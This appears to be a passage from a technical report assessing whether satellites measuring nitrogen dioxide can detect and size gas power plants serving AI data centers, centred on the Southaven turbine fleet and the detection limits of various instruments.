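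The gas supply limits how much power the turbines could have generated, but not how much NOx they emitted per unit of gas. For the August peak of 1,250 kg/h to be right, the fleet would have had to emit four to seven times as much NOx per unit of gas as the stack tests suggest. Those tests covered well-run machines elsewhere, and the Southaven fleet has no continuous NOx monitoring, so nobody outside the company can check how well the water injection worked.

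A rough calculation from Qiang's satellite result gives about 600 kg/h, which is between the two figures. In a wind of 4 metres per second, gas takes about 21 minutes to travel the 5 km from the turbines to the edge of the study area. At 216 kg/h, that area would hold 75 kg of NOx. With the usual NOx-to-NO2 ratio of 1.38, this would raise the average NO2 column by 0.9 × 10¹⁵. But much of the fresh NO would not yet have become NO2, and satellites underestimate gas near the ground, so the reported rise might be only about 0.4 × 10¹⁵. The observed rise was 1.10 × 10¹⁵, which would require emissions of about 600 kg/h.

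In a wind of 2 metres per second, the gas would stay twice as long and 300 kg/h would be enough. At Southaven, periods with wind below 3 metres per second made up 37 percent of the observation opportunities but accounted for about three-quarters of the increase. The calculation is too crude to settle the dispute, but it suggests that the inventory may be too low and the calibrated satellite estimate too high.

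The late-summer measurements also fit poorly with the inventory. In August and September, the NO2 excess was 2.4 times as large as from April to July, or 2.1 times after the team excluded scans with wildfire smoke. Yet the gas-supply estimate for roughly the same period is almost the same as the earlier inventory. Weaker winds could explain some of the growth, as could turbines that emitted more NOx than estimated from their emission factors.

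The size of the smallest plant the satellites could have detected also depends on which rate is right. Qiang and colleagues state that a change of about 100 kg/h would be detectable at this site. If 216 kg/h produced the rise of 1.10 × 10¹⁵, 100 kg/h would produce about 0.51 × 10¹⁵, close to the uncertainty in their measurement. If 870 kg/h produced it, 100 kg/h would produce only 0.13 × 10¹⁵, and the plant would need to emit about 400 kg/h to produce 0.51 × 10¹⁵.

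### Comparison with the permit

Gauld and colleagues report that the average of 870 kg/h is about 19 times (95 percent confidence interval 11 to 26) the 47 kg/h expected under the March 2026 permit. They got the 47 kg/h by adding up the permit's hourly limits, which exclude start-up and shutdown. The annual limits include those periods and total slightly less, about 42 kg/h.

The permit covers the permanent turbines, which xAI is still building, and not the temporary ones that the satellites detected. The factor of 19 therefore compares the temporary turbines' NOx emissions with what their planned replacements are supposed to emit, and does not by itself show that xAI broke the permit. With Qiang's inventory, the factor would be about 5.

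Mississippi's environmental regulator had told xAI that the temporary turbines needed no permit because they were on trailers and would run for less than 12 months. *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (News From The States) reports that the agency agreed in July 2026 to let 13 of them stay longer. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, is suing over the turbines under the Clean Air Act. *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit* (Ireland, 2026) reports that a federal court refused to dismiss the case in November.

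Most of the turbines without SCR must shut down between March and July 2027, which will allow another test of the satellite results. If those turbines caused the increase in NO2, Qiang and colleagues expect levels near the plant to fall clearly below those in the same months of 2026. Such a fall would strengthen the case that the turbines were responsible, but choosing between 216 and 870 kg/h would still require measurements from the stacks at Southaven, ideally before the turbines shut down.

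## Can finer-resolution satellites detect smaller plants?

Finer-resolution satellites have not so far been able to detect smaller plants. Landsat and Sentinel-2, American and European satellites that photograph the land in pixels of 10 to 60 metres, can also show NO2 plumes. But *Quantifying NOx point sources with Landsat and Sentinel-2 satellite observations* (Varon, Jervis and colleagues, 2024) puts their detection limit at about 500 kg of NOx an hour, and only over bright, uniform ground. In averaged TROPOMI images, the limit over such ground is about 110 kg an hour. The finer images have been more useful for telling neighbouring plants apart. A pair of small satellites due in 2028 could also detect weaker plumes, though their operators will have to point them at a site.

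### What a smaller pixel gains and loses

When a plume is narrower than a pixel, the satellite measures an average of the plume and the cleaner air beside it. Halving the pixel's width doubles the plume's contribution to the pixel's average NO2 column, until the pixel is as narrow as the plume.

With the same optics and exposure, a pixel half as wide receives a quarter of the light, which doubles the random noise in its nitrogen dioxide measurement. The plume's signal also doubles if the plume is still narrower than the smaller pixel, so the signal-to-noise ratio in one pixel stays the same.

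The gain comes from having more pixels along the plume to average. If p is the pixel width, then

signal-to-noise ratio of the whole plume ∝ 1 ÷ √p, as long as p is larger than the plume's width

For a plume 1 km wide, shrinking the pixels from 5.5 km to 1 km improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of 2.3. Shrinking them to 30 metres gives no further improvement, because an analyst has to average about 1,100 of these pixels to match the precision of a single 1 km pixel.

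The table applies this to a plant emitting 100 kg/h, assuming a plume 1 km wide at 5 km downwind and the same wind and chemistry as in the earlier 400 kg/h example. EnMAP is a German land-mapping satellite, and CO2M and TANGO are planned European missions. The noise figures for EnMAP and TANGO come from *TANGO CO2 and NO2 observations* (Borsdorff, Krol and colleagues, 2026), and the CO2M figure is that mission's requirement.

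| Instrument | Pixel width | Column added by the plume, 10¹⁵ | Noise in one pixel, 10¹⁵ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TROPOMI | 5.5 km | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| CO2M | 2 km | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| TANGO | 300 m | 3 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| EnMAP | 30 m | 3 | 18 | 0.2 |

TANGO's measurements are less noisy than scaling from TROPOMI would predict. Cutting TROPOMI's pixels to 300 metres would raise their noise to about 7 × 10¹⁵, so TANGO must collect roughly ten times as much light from each square kilometre. The tradeoff is that it covers a strip only 30 km wide. A 5 km stretch of the plume would fill about 55 of its pixels, and averaging them would cut the noise to 0.3 × 10¹⁵, a tenth of the signal. One pass could then, in principle, reveal a 100 kg/h plant, but uneven pollution and errors in the estimated brightness of the ground don't average out this way.

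Chemistry also limits the gain from smaller pixels. They should help most near the stack, where the plume is narrowest, but most of the NOx there is still NO. In three EnMAP images, Borsdorff and colleagues found that NO converted to NO2 over a characteristic distance of 1.5 to 3.2 km.

### Finding NO2 in a blue photograph

Landsat 8 records a single brightness for its whole "ultrablue" band, from 435 to 451 nanometres, so there is no detailed spectrum to fit, and a dark patch could be NO2 or just darker ground.

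Varon and colleagues get around this by comparing two images of the same place. They choose a second day when the wind direction differed by at least 60 degrees, so that the plume lay elsewhere. To find a day when the ground looked similar, they compare the red band, where NO2 absorbs about 47 times less light than in the ultrablue. They then divide one ultrablue image by the other, after scaling them to the same overall brightness:

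added NO2 along the light path = −ln(brightness ratio) ÷ absorption strength of NO2

After converting this to a vertical column, they calculate the emission rate by the cross-sectional flux method.

The ground has to look almost the same on both days. At Riyadh, a very dense plume, with 120 × 10¹⁵ molecules of NO2 per square centimetre, dims the ultrablue band by 8 or 9 percent. If the ground itself darkened by 1 percent between the images, the calculation would produce a false NO2 signal of about 13 to 16 × 10¹⁵ molecules per square centimetre. A 400 kg/h plant with a plume 1 km wide adds only about 12 × 10¹⁵.

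Crops, damp soil and shadows can easily change the ground's brightness by more than 1 percent. Desert changes less, and because it is uniform, a slight misalignment of the two images causes little error. Its bright surface also reflects more light through the lowest air, where the plume is.

Steam is another problem, because condensed water in the exhaust scatters light and can hide the NO2. The team discarded images with visible steam or soot and suggested gas plants in warm, dry regions as the best targets.

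### Five plants in Saudi Arabia and Wyoming

| Plant | Fuel | Capacity, GW | Image | NOx estimate, kg/h | Earlier or independent figure, kg/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riyadh 8 | Gas and diesel | 2.1 | Sentinel-2, July 2020 | 1,160 | 1,690 (TROPOMI, 2017–18) |
| Riyadh 9 | Crude oil, gas and diesel | 1.7 | Sentinel-2, June 2021 | 3,490 | 3,900 (TROPOMI, 2018) |
| Qurayyah I | Gas | 3.9 | Landsat 8, October 2021 | 1,930 | 3,310 for both Qurayyah plants (inventory, 2010) |
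| Qurayyah II | Gas | 3.8 | Landsat 8, October 2021 | 1,470 | |
| Jim Bridger, Wyoming | Coal | 2.4 | Landsat 8, August 2020 | 600 | 800 (stack monitor, same hour) |

Varon and colleagues put the typical error at 30 percent or more, with estimates 11 percent too low on average. They suspect the estimates are low because each image shows only about ten minutes of the plume's travel, which is too short for all the NO to convert to NO2. There is little evidence for the 30 percent figure, because only the Bridger estimate was compared with a stack reading from the same hour. The others were compared with an inventory or with TROPOMI estimates, mostly from different years.

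Satellites with small pixels can separate the plumes of sources that are close together. Landsat, unlike TROPOMI, could separate the plumes of the two Qurayyah plants, which are less than 3 km apart. At Riyadh 9, Sentinel-2's 10-metre blue band separated the plumes of individual stacks.

The Bridger plant is a better guide to American conditions. Only one of eleven suitable Landsat 8 passes in 2020 showed a plume, when the wind near the ground was just 1.6 metres per second. The plant was emitting 800 kg/h at the time, twice the rate at which TROPOMI has a 50% chance of detecting a plant in one pass.

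### 132 plumes from one plant

Riyadh 9 is in open desert about 50 km east of the city. Landsat 7 and 8 captured 132 measurable plumes there from 2009 to 2021, and a plume was clear in 76 percent of the Landsat 8 passes. Estimated emissions averaged 3,480 kg/h, with a standard deviation of 2,210 kg/h. Emissions were higher in summer, probably because air conditioning raises demand for power. They were 1.9 times winter emissions, or 3.4 times excluding two unusually high January estimates.

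Landsat measurements from December 2017 to October 2018 gave an average of 3,300 kg/h, compared with the 3,900 kg/h that Beirle and colleagues estimated from TROPOMI for 2018. Both figures could be right, because Landsat passes in mid-morning and TROPOMI in the early afternoon, when air conditioners may be using more power. The Landsat average leaves out passes with no visible plume, so it is too high if emissions were low on some of those days.

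The 500 kg/h detection limit comes indirectly from this record, in which the lowest estimate was 370 kg/h. The plant usually emitted several times as much, so the record contains few tests near 500 kg/h. Nobody knows what the plant emitted on the days when Landsat detected nothing.

The method's main advantage is that Landsat has had a blue band since 1982, so an analyst can search its archive for strong plumes from decades before TROPOMI.

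### NO2 and CO2 in the same plume

EnMAP, launched in April 2022, also has 30-metre pixels, but it splits light into many bands. In *High-resolution observations of NO2 and CO2 emission plumes from EnMAP satellite measurements*, Borger, Beirle and colleagues (2025) used EnMAP to map both NO2 and CO2 in single plumes for the first time. They followed the plumes for tens of kilometres.

In *High-resolution ENMAP satellite measurements of NO2 and CO2 in power plant plumes*, Wagner, Beirle and colleagues apply the spectral fit used for TROPOMI to EnMAP's much coarser spectra. They fit NO2 between 424 and 492 nanometres. EnMAP can distinguish wavelengths about 6.5 nanometres apart, compared with 0.4 for GOME-2, an older instrument built to measure gases. The coarser resolution blurs much of the fine spectral structure that identifies NO2, but unlike the Landsat method, the fit doesn't need a second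 image.

The sites were Matla, a coal plant in South Africa, and the Riyadh 9 and 10 plants. Borsdorff and colleagues analysed the same maps again and averaged the original CO2 estimates over the first 10 km of each plume:

| Plant | Date in 2023 | CO2, million tonnes a year | Approximate NOx, kg/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matla | 5 October | 28.1 | 4,600 |
| Riyadh 10 | 11 July | 46.0 | 8,000 |
| Riyadh 9 | 15 July | 52.6 | 6,800 |

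The values in the NOx column are rough conversions from the CO2 rates, using the ratio of CO2 to NO2 far downwind, so any error in a CO2 rate carries over. Borger and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of their CO2 rates at about 20 to 30 percent, and Borsdorff's estimates from the same images were within about 10 percent of theirs.

That agreement is weak evidence that the rates are right, and the Riyadh 9 figure looks much too high. It equals 6,000 tonnes of CO2 an hour, or 3.5 tonnes per megawatt-hour if the plant ran at its listed 1.7 GW. Burning crude oil should release about 0.8 tonnes per megawatt-hour. Either the plant has grown well beyond its listed capacity or the estimate is several times too high.

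The NO2 noise of 18 × 10¹⁵ in the first table is also uncertain. Borsdorff and colleagues measured it from the scatter in the background of the Matla image after Borger's team had removed stripes and smoothed the image, so the original noise was probably higher. Smoothing also correlates the errors in neighbouring pixels, so averaging those pixels reduces the noise less.

EnMAP, like Landsat, is good at separating nearby sources. Wagner, Beirle and Borger (2024) report in *High-resolution satellite measurements of NO2 and CO2 in power plant plumes* that it can distinguish plants only a few hundred metres apart. This resolution could help at Southaven, where a utility's plant stands close to the Colossus 2 turbines, if both plumes were strong enough to detect.

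### Did any of these plants have modern controls?

Qurayyah I and II burn gas, but neither study indicates that they use selective catalytic reduction (SCR). If the plants were running at full output, their estimated emissions would equal about 0.5 and 0.4 kg/MWh, close to the rate for a turbine guaranteed at 25 ppm. With SCR, at 0.03 kg/MWh and 3.9 GW, Qurayyah I would emit about 120 kg/h, well below the 500 kg/h detection limit. Landsat would therefore probably miss one of the world's largest gas plants if that plant had good emission controls.

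Bridger has low-NOx burners, but it burns coal. EnMAP (2025) describes the plants in Borger's study as coal-fired too, but the Riyadh plants are not, although Matla is.

### Satellites that search and satellites that inspect

EMIT, a NASA instrument on the International Space Station, has produced the largest set of fine-resolution NO2 detections. In *Fully Automatic Trace Gas Plume Detection*, Růžička, Thompson and colleagues (2026) searched about 7,200 EMIT images and found 219 NO2 plumes. They identified candidates with software trained on the shapes of methane plumes, then checked whether the light in each one matched NO2's absorption.

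Real plumes and false alarms received similar scores, so people had to tell them apart. The 219 plumes come from fewer than 219 sites, because once the team found a plume at a site, it examined every other EMIT image of that site. Růžička and colleagues give no emission rates for NO2, so their study can't show whether EMIT detects smaller plants than Landsat does. But it does show that a search at this resolution is possible, and the archive holds more than 220,000 images.

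The table lists satellites that can measure NO2 at a resolution of about 3 km or finer. A search tool collects images everywhere it passes, while an inspection tool collects them only at locations chosen in advance.

| Satellite | Pixel size | Coverage | Use | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat 8 and 9 | 30 m | Global, every 8 days | Inspection | Operating |
| Sentinel-2 | 10 or 60 m | Global, every 5 days | Inspection | Operating |
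| EnMAP | 30 m | 30 km strip | Inspection | In orbit since 2022 |
| EMIT | 60 m | Irregular | Search | Operating |
| GOSAT-GW, focus mode | 1–3 km | 90 km square, on request | Inspection | In orbit; NO2 data due in spring 2027 |
| CO2M | 2 km | Global, about every 11 days per satellite | Search | Launch planned for late 2027 |
| TANGO | 300 m | 30 km strip, on request | Inspection | Launch planned for 2028 |

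Landsat and Sentinel-2 routinely image all land, but the analyst still has to know a plant's location to use the NO2 method. The analyst also has to pick a wind direction, find matching images and often remove false patches by hand.

GOSAT-GW, a Japanese satellite launched in June 2025, passes over the same ground every three days at about 13:30. Its standard mode covers the whole world, but its 10 km pixels are coarser than TROPOMI's. NIES, the Japanese institute that processes the data, included a first NO2 map of Los Angeles at 3 km resolution in *Initial analysis results of focus-mode observation data* (2026). The map, made from uncalibrated data, shows a plume drifting from sources near the coast, but NIES gave no figure for the map's precision. *Update on GOSAT series (1, 2 and GW)*, by Tanimoto, Matsunaga and colleagues, still listed the satellite as in its initial calibration and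 validation phase in 2026.

CO2M should be the best of the group for finding NO2 sources. Its main advantage over TROPOMI would be separating sources that merge in TROPOMI's maps. By the scaling above, its 2 km pixels would improve the signal-to-noise ratio of a whole plume only modestly, and each satellite would pass over a given site far less often than TROPOMI does.

TANGO consists of two small satellites that fly within a minute of each other, one measuring NO2 and the other CO2 and methane. Its planners expect to observe more than 10,000 industrial sites a year. Borsdorff and colleagues tested this approach on simulated coal plants emitting the equivalent of about 570 to 3,500 kg of NOx an hour, so they did not establish the weakest NO2 plume the satellites could detect.

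TANGO's CO2 measurement may matter more for a gas plant with SCR, because SCR removes NOx but not CO2. TANGO's designers want it to detect, in a single pass, a source that emits 2.5 million tonnes of CO2 a year. A simple-cycle gas plant running steadily at about 520 MW emits that much. However, Borsdorff and colleagues use the NO2 plume to choose which pixels to include when adding up the CO2, which roughly doubles the precision. A 520 MW plant with good SCR would emit only about 16 kg of NOx an hour, probably too little to outline the plume, so the smallest such plant that TANGO can detect may be larger than 520 MW.

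## Would a captive plant of tens to hundreds of megawatts stand out?

A captive gas plant of tens to hundreds of megawatts would usually stand out only if it ran without SCR, and then mainly near the upper end of that range. Below about 100 MW, even turbines with no emission controls would be hard to detect outside a desert. With SCR, a plant of several gigawatts could stay below the detection limit.

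### The smallest visible plant

The smallest plant that TROPOMI should detect at full load follows from the detection limit and the emission factor:

smallest visible plant (MW) = detection limit (kg/h) ÷ emission factor (kg/MWh)

The detection limits in the 2023 catalog are 396 kg/h of NOx over ordinary ground and 108 kg/h over bright, cloudless desert. A trailer-mounted turbine at 25 ppm emits 0.42 kg/MWh, so a plant made up of these turbines would need to generate about 950 MW to reach the limit over ordinary ground.

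The table includes two estimates for the Southaven turbines without SCR. Qiang and colleagues estimated an average of 0.46 kg/MWh, about half the 0.93 kg/MWh that Gauld and colleagues inferred from TEMPO.

| Exhaust | Emission factor, kg/MWh | Smallest plant over ordinary ground, MW | Smallest plant over desert, MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined cycle with SCR, 2 ppm | 0.026 | 15,000 | 4,200 |
| Single turbine with SCR, 2 ppm | 0.034 | 12,000 | 3,200 |
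| Best lean premixed combustion, 9 ppm | 0.15 | 2,600 | 720 |
| Trailer-mounted turbine, 25 ppm | 0.42 | 950 | 260 |
| Southaven without SCR, Qiang and colleagues | 0.46 | 860 | 230 |
| Southaven without SCR, Gauld and colleagues | 0.93 | 430 | 120 |
| No controls | 1.45 | 270 | 75 |

The top rows may understate how large a plant must be to be visible. Qiang and colleagues report that stack tests of seven turbines with SCR at a data center campus in Abilene, Texas, gave about 0.02 kg/MWh. At that rate, the smallest visible plant over ordinary ground would be about 20,000 MW.

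The smallest visible plant would be twice as large if the true detection limit were double the assumed one, or if the true emission factor were half the assumed one. If each input could independently be wrong by a factor of two, the combined uncertainty is a factor of about 2.7, which gives the 950 MW estimate a range of roughly 350 to 2,500 MW.

A plant at half load would need twice the installed capacity to emit as much as one at full load if its emission factor stayed the same, but emission controls often work worse at low load. At 150 ppm, the low-load limit that EPA proposed for smaller turbines, the emission factor is about 2.5 kg/MWh. A plant generating only 160 MW would then reach 396 kg/h.

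Most planned plants belong in the top two rows. Bird and colleagues estimate that the 74 gas plants for data centers in their study, with a combined capacity of 143 GW, would emit 44,281 US tons of NOx a year. That is about 4,600 kg/h in total, or 32 kg/h per gigawatt. By comparison, Beirle and colleagues estimate about 9,900 kg/h for the strongest source in their catalog, the neighbouring Matla and Kriel coal plants in South Africa.

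None of the 74 plants would reach the ordinary limit of 396 kg/h. The highest figure, for the 11.2 GW Project Matador in Texas, is about 370 kg/h. Among the plants under 1 GW with published estimates, the highest combined total for the main regulated pollutants is 1,650 tons a year, so that plant's NOx emissions must be below 171 kg/h. These totals assume that the planned controls work.

### Three plants in three places

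An analyst who already knows a plant's location can improve on the catalog's limits by averaging wind-rotated images of that site. The next table gives an estimate of the weakest source that would then exceed three times the total error.

The TROPOMI calculation uses the earlier estimate that a 100 kg/h plant adds 0.37 × 10¹⁵ molecules per square centimetre at 15 km downwind. The scatter between images is 0.5 × 10¹⁵ in the desert, 1.0 × 10¹⁵ over farmland and 2.0 × 10¹⁵ on a city's outskirts. A fixed error of 0.1 × 10¹⁵, or 0.2 × 10¹⁵ near the city, remains however many images the analyst averages. The desert site gets 20 usable passes a month and 250 a year, and the other two sites get 10 a month and 100 a year. All these values are assumptions, though 100 passes a year is within the range of 38 to 170 that Kuhlmann and colleagues obtained at real plants.

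The TEMPO figures come from the 213 kg/h scatter in Gauld's half-month estimates at isolated plants, assuming that errors in different half-months are independent.

| Instrument and place | Weakest detectable source after a month, kg/h | After a year, kg/h |
|---|---|---|
| TROPOMI, desert | 120 | 85 |
| TROPOMI, farmland | 270 | 115 |
| TROPOMI, city outskirts | 540 | 230 |
| TEMPO, isolated plant | 450 | 130 |

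TEMPO's figures look worse partly because they come from real plants and include wind errors. The TROPOMI calculation leaves out most of those errors, so the table doesn't show which instrument is better. Results for a winter month could also be much worse than those in the table. In Kuhlmann's study, only 16 percent of the usable estimates at American plants came from winter, which would leave two to nine passes a month.

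**50 MW of engines with SCR.** Engines that just meet the federal standard would emit about 7 kg/h of NOx after SCR removes 90 percent. At the 2 ppm that Bird and colleagues assume, the engines would emit 1.5 kg/h. Neither TROPOMI nor TEMPO would detect the plant in any of the three places, even after a year of averaging. Even in the desert, 7 kg/h would add about 0.03 × 10¹⁵ molecules/cm² to the NO₂ column, a quarter of the error that remains after a year.

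A plant with 300 MW of turbines and no SCR would emit about 126 kg/h at 25 ppm or 435 kg/h with no emission controls, and this difference matters in all three places.

- In the desert, TROPOMI could just detect the 25 ppm plant after a month and would detect it clearly after a year. The uncontrolled plant would be obvious within a month.
- Over farmland, a month of TROPOMI data would reveal only the uncontrolled plant. After a year, the 25 ppm plant would be close to the limit for both instruments. TEMPO would need slightly more than a month for the uncontrolled plant.
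- On a city's outskirts, TROPOMI would miss both after a month. After a year it would detect the uncontrolled plant but probably not the one at 25 ppm.

Qiang and colleagues found that the NO₂ column at Southaven rose by 0.16 × 10¹⁵ per 100 MW, which allows a rough check on the city case. At that rate, a 300 MW fleet without SCR would add 0.48 × 10¹⁵, with a 95 percent interval of about 0.15 to 0.78 × 10¹⁵. This calculation avoids the dispute over how much NOx the turbines emit because it converts megawatts directly into a change in the column.

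The uncertainty in Qiang's four-month result was about ±0.54 × 10¹⁵, so four months of data might not reveal a 300 MW fleet. A full year of equally good data could reduce the uncertainty to about ±0.31 × 10¹⁵, which would probably be enough to detect the fleet. A fleet running steadily at full output could add more nitrogen dioxide than Southaven's did, because many of Southaven's turbines were probably idle or at part load.

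A **1 GW plant with SCR** would emit about 34 kg/h at 2 ppm, well below every figure in the table, so neither instrument would detect it within a year, even in the desert. The main exception is the period before the SCR is working. If the developer first supplied the same 1 GW from trailer-mounted turbines at 25 ppm, emissions would be about 420 kg/h. TROPOMI could detect that within a month over farmland and within a year near a city, and the plume would disappear when the permanent plant took over.

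### Do real gas plants appear?

The TVA gas plant next to Colossus 2, a combined-cycle plant of roughly 800 MW, is a useful test. Its stack monitors recorded 21 kg/h, about one-nineteenth of the catalog's ordinary limit. On Gauld's TEMPO map from before the Colossus 2 turbines arrived, the highest NO2 was over urban Memphis, not at this plant.

The site also has mobile turbines with SCR. In Qiang's inventory, these generated about 22 percent of the fleet's electricity between April and July 2026 but emitted only 2 percent of its NOx. That works out to roughly 130 MW of generation and 4 or 5 kg/h of NOx. If xAI had brought only those turbines, TEMPO would almost certainly not have detected them.

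Few American gas plants are likely to appear in the 2023 catalog on their own. To average 396 kg/h, a plant must emit about 3,500 tonnes of NOx a year. Beirle and colleagues print the catalog's ten strongest sources and every hundredth source after that, and two of these 21 entries are American:

| Entry | Listed power plants | City within 15 km | NOx estimate, kg/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 500, South Carolina | Williams and Hagood | North Charleston | 830 ± 140 |
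| Rank 800, Texas | Beaumont Refinery | Beaumont | 540 ± 110 |

Hagood is a small set of gas turbines, but Williams is a much larger coal plant. Hagood's name in the catalog is therefore not evidence that TROPOMI could detect Hagood alone. Beaumont is closer to a captive plant, since the listed power plant is at a refinery, but the refinery's furnaces and the city's traffic also emit NOx.

The German entries have the same problem. Gas plants in Nuremberg and Mainz match catalog sources of about 580 kg/h each, but both are in urban areas, and a glassworks near the Mainz plant also reports NOx emissions. None of these examples is an isolated gas plant with modern controls.

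The American comparison gives a rough detection rate for plants that emit more than 396 kg/h. The automatic search matched 41 sites away from large cities and missed 38 plants, a rate of about 52 percent. If an analyst who already knew where the plants were could accept the 26 missed plants that failed only the significance tests, the rate would rise to about 85 percent. Most of these plants probably burn coal, and many emit far more than 396 kg/h, so the rate for a gas plant just above that limit would be lower.

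### What would a detection prove?

A plume that repeatedly follows the wind away from a known gas plant is good evidence that something there is burning fuel, but it is a poor guide to how many megawatts the plant generates, because emissions per megawatt depend on the turbines' pollution controls. An emission rate of 400 kg/h could come from about 275 MW of uncontrolled turbines or 12,000 MW of turbines controlled to 2 ppm.

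Even at Southaven, where analysts have a list of the turbines, converting an emission rate to megawatts can produce large errors. Dividing Gauld's 870 kg/h by Qiang's 0.46 kg/MWh gives about 1,900 MW, more than the 1,540 MW of turbines without SCR on site by August 2026. Dividing Qiang's 216 kg/h by Gauld's 0.93 kg/MWh gives only about 230 MW.

Converting megawatts to AI chips (GPUs) adds less uncertainty than converting NOx emissions to megawatts. Gauld and colleagues report that Colossus 2 had roughly 770,000 chips in July 2026 and a computing power demand of nearly 1 GW, or about 1.3 kW per chip. This agrees with Scher and Thiergart's estimate of 130 MW for 100,000 H100 chips. At that rate, a plume of 400 kg/h could correspond to anything from about 210,000 to 9 million chips.

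That calculation assumes that all the electricity goes to AI chips. The same plume could come from a plant that supplies a factory, a cryptocurrency mine or the public grid. If a campus also has a grid connection, its computers may use more power than its turbines generate. NO2 measurements can't show whether the computers are training a new model or answering users' questions with an old one.

Changes at one site are easier to interpret, but only while the emission factor stays the same. At Southaven, NO2 should fall in 2027 as the temporary turbines are removed, but that won't mean the data center is using less power, because xAI is building a permanent plant with SCR.

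The factor could also change before then. Under the current deadlines, permission for the mobile turbines with SCR expires at the end of 2026, before most of the other turbines must be removed. Qiang and colleagues calculate that this would raise the average emission rate of the authorized fleet by about 16 percent in January 2027. An analyst using the old factor could mistake the increase for higher output.

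Gas deliveries are a much better measure of megawatts than NOx emissions are. With the heat rates that Bird and colleagues use, the electricity generated could vary by a factor of about 1.4 for a given amount of gas, compared with more than forty for a given amount of NOx. Pipeline records show that contracted gas capacity at the Southaven site rose on 7 May 2026, the same month the fleet reached 1.5 GW.

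### What would a non-detection prove?

A non-detection is evidence that a plant is idle only if the plant would have produced a detectable plume when running. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

P(running | no plume) = P(no plume | running) × P(running) ÷ P(no plume)

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a known 300 MW plant on farmland ran throughout the past year. The plant would emit 435 kg/h with no controls and about 10 kg/h with SCR. Suppose also that the chance of detecting the uncontrolled plant is 85 percent, the optimistic rate, and that the chance of a false detection when the plant is idle is 5 percent. With SCR, the plant emits so little that the chance of an apparent detection is also about 5 percent.

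If the turbines have no controls, the calculation is

P(running | no plume) = (0.15 × 0.5) ÷ (0.15 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5) = 14 percent

The last row of the table covers an analyst who doesn't know what controls the plant has but thinks SCR is 80 percent likely.

| Exhaust controls | Chance of no plume if running | Chance of no plume if idle | Chance it was running, given no plume |
|---|---|---|---|
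| None | 15% | 95% | 14% |
| SCR | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| Unknown, 80% likely to be SCR | 79% | 95% | 45% |

The missing plume is fairly strong evidence that the uncontrolled plant was idle. Assuming an 85 percent detection rate, there is a 14 percent chance that it was running. With the catalog's 52 percent rate, the chance would be 34 percent. For the plant with SCR, the missing plume doesn't change the probability that it was running, and neither would another year without a plume.

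When a plant's emission controls are unknown, a non-detection is more informative about the controls than about whether the plant ran. It lowers the chance that the plant was running only from 50 to 45 percent, but it raises the chance that the plant had SCR, if it was running, from 80 to 96 percent.

### Where would the method be useful?

Gauld and colleagues argue that satellites could monitor power generation for data centers worldwide. The Southaven case supports this for large fleets without SCR, and an analyst might not need to know in advance where to look. Qiang and colleagues searched TEMPO data for lasting rises in NO2 across the contiguous United States without using any plant locations. For August and September 2026, Southaven ranked first among 227,072 grid cells. In searches with other periods and settings, only the site of a Colorado wildfire ever ranked above it.

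Temporary turbine fleets are a promising target because developers often install them first and their owners can move them to new sites. Satellite measurements could therefore show that a campus has started generating power before its permanent plant is ready. They could also show whether turbines that an operator describes as idle or well controlled are producing a large plume.

But a fleet of 1.8 GW, mostly without SCR, is much easier to detect than a captive plant of 50 or 300 MW. SCR would remove most of the signal, and it also works on mobile turbines. At Southaven, seven of the first eight units had it. A developer may install SCR simply to get a permit, not to hide the plant.

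Deliberate concealment would also be fairly cheap. Qiang and colleagues estimate that SCR on new turbines costs about $13,100 to $14,300 per tonne of NOx removed, in 2019 dollars, if the turbines run for 30 years. Cutting a 300 MW plant's emissions from 126 to 10 kg/h would remove about 1,000 tonnes a year and cost roughly $13 million to $15 million a year. The plant could power more than 200,000 AI chips, which would cost billions of dollars.

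An analyst would need further evidence to establish whether a plant is running, how much power it generates and whether that power goes to AI. This evidence would include gas-delivery records, thermal images of the stacks, turbine and permit records, and information about the data center, such as its electrical connections, cooling equipment and chip purchases.
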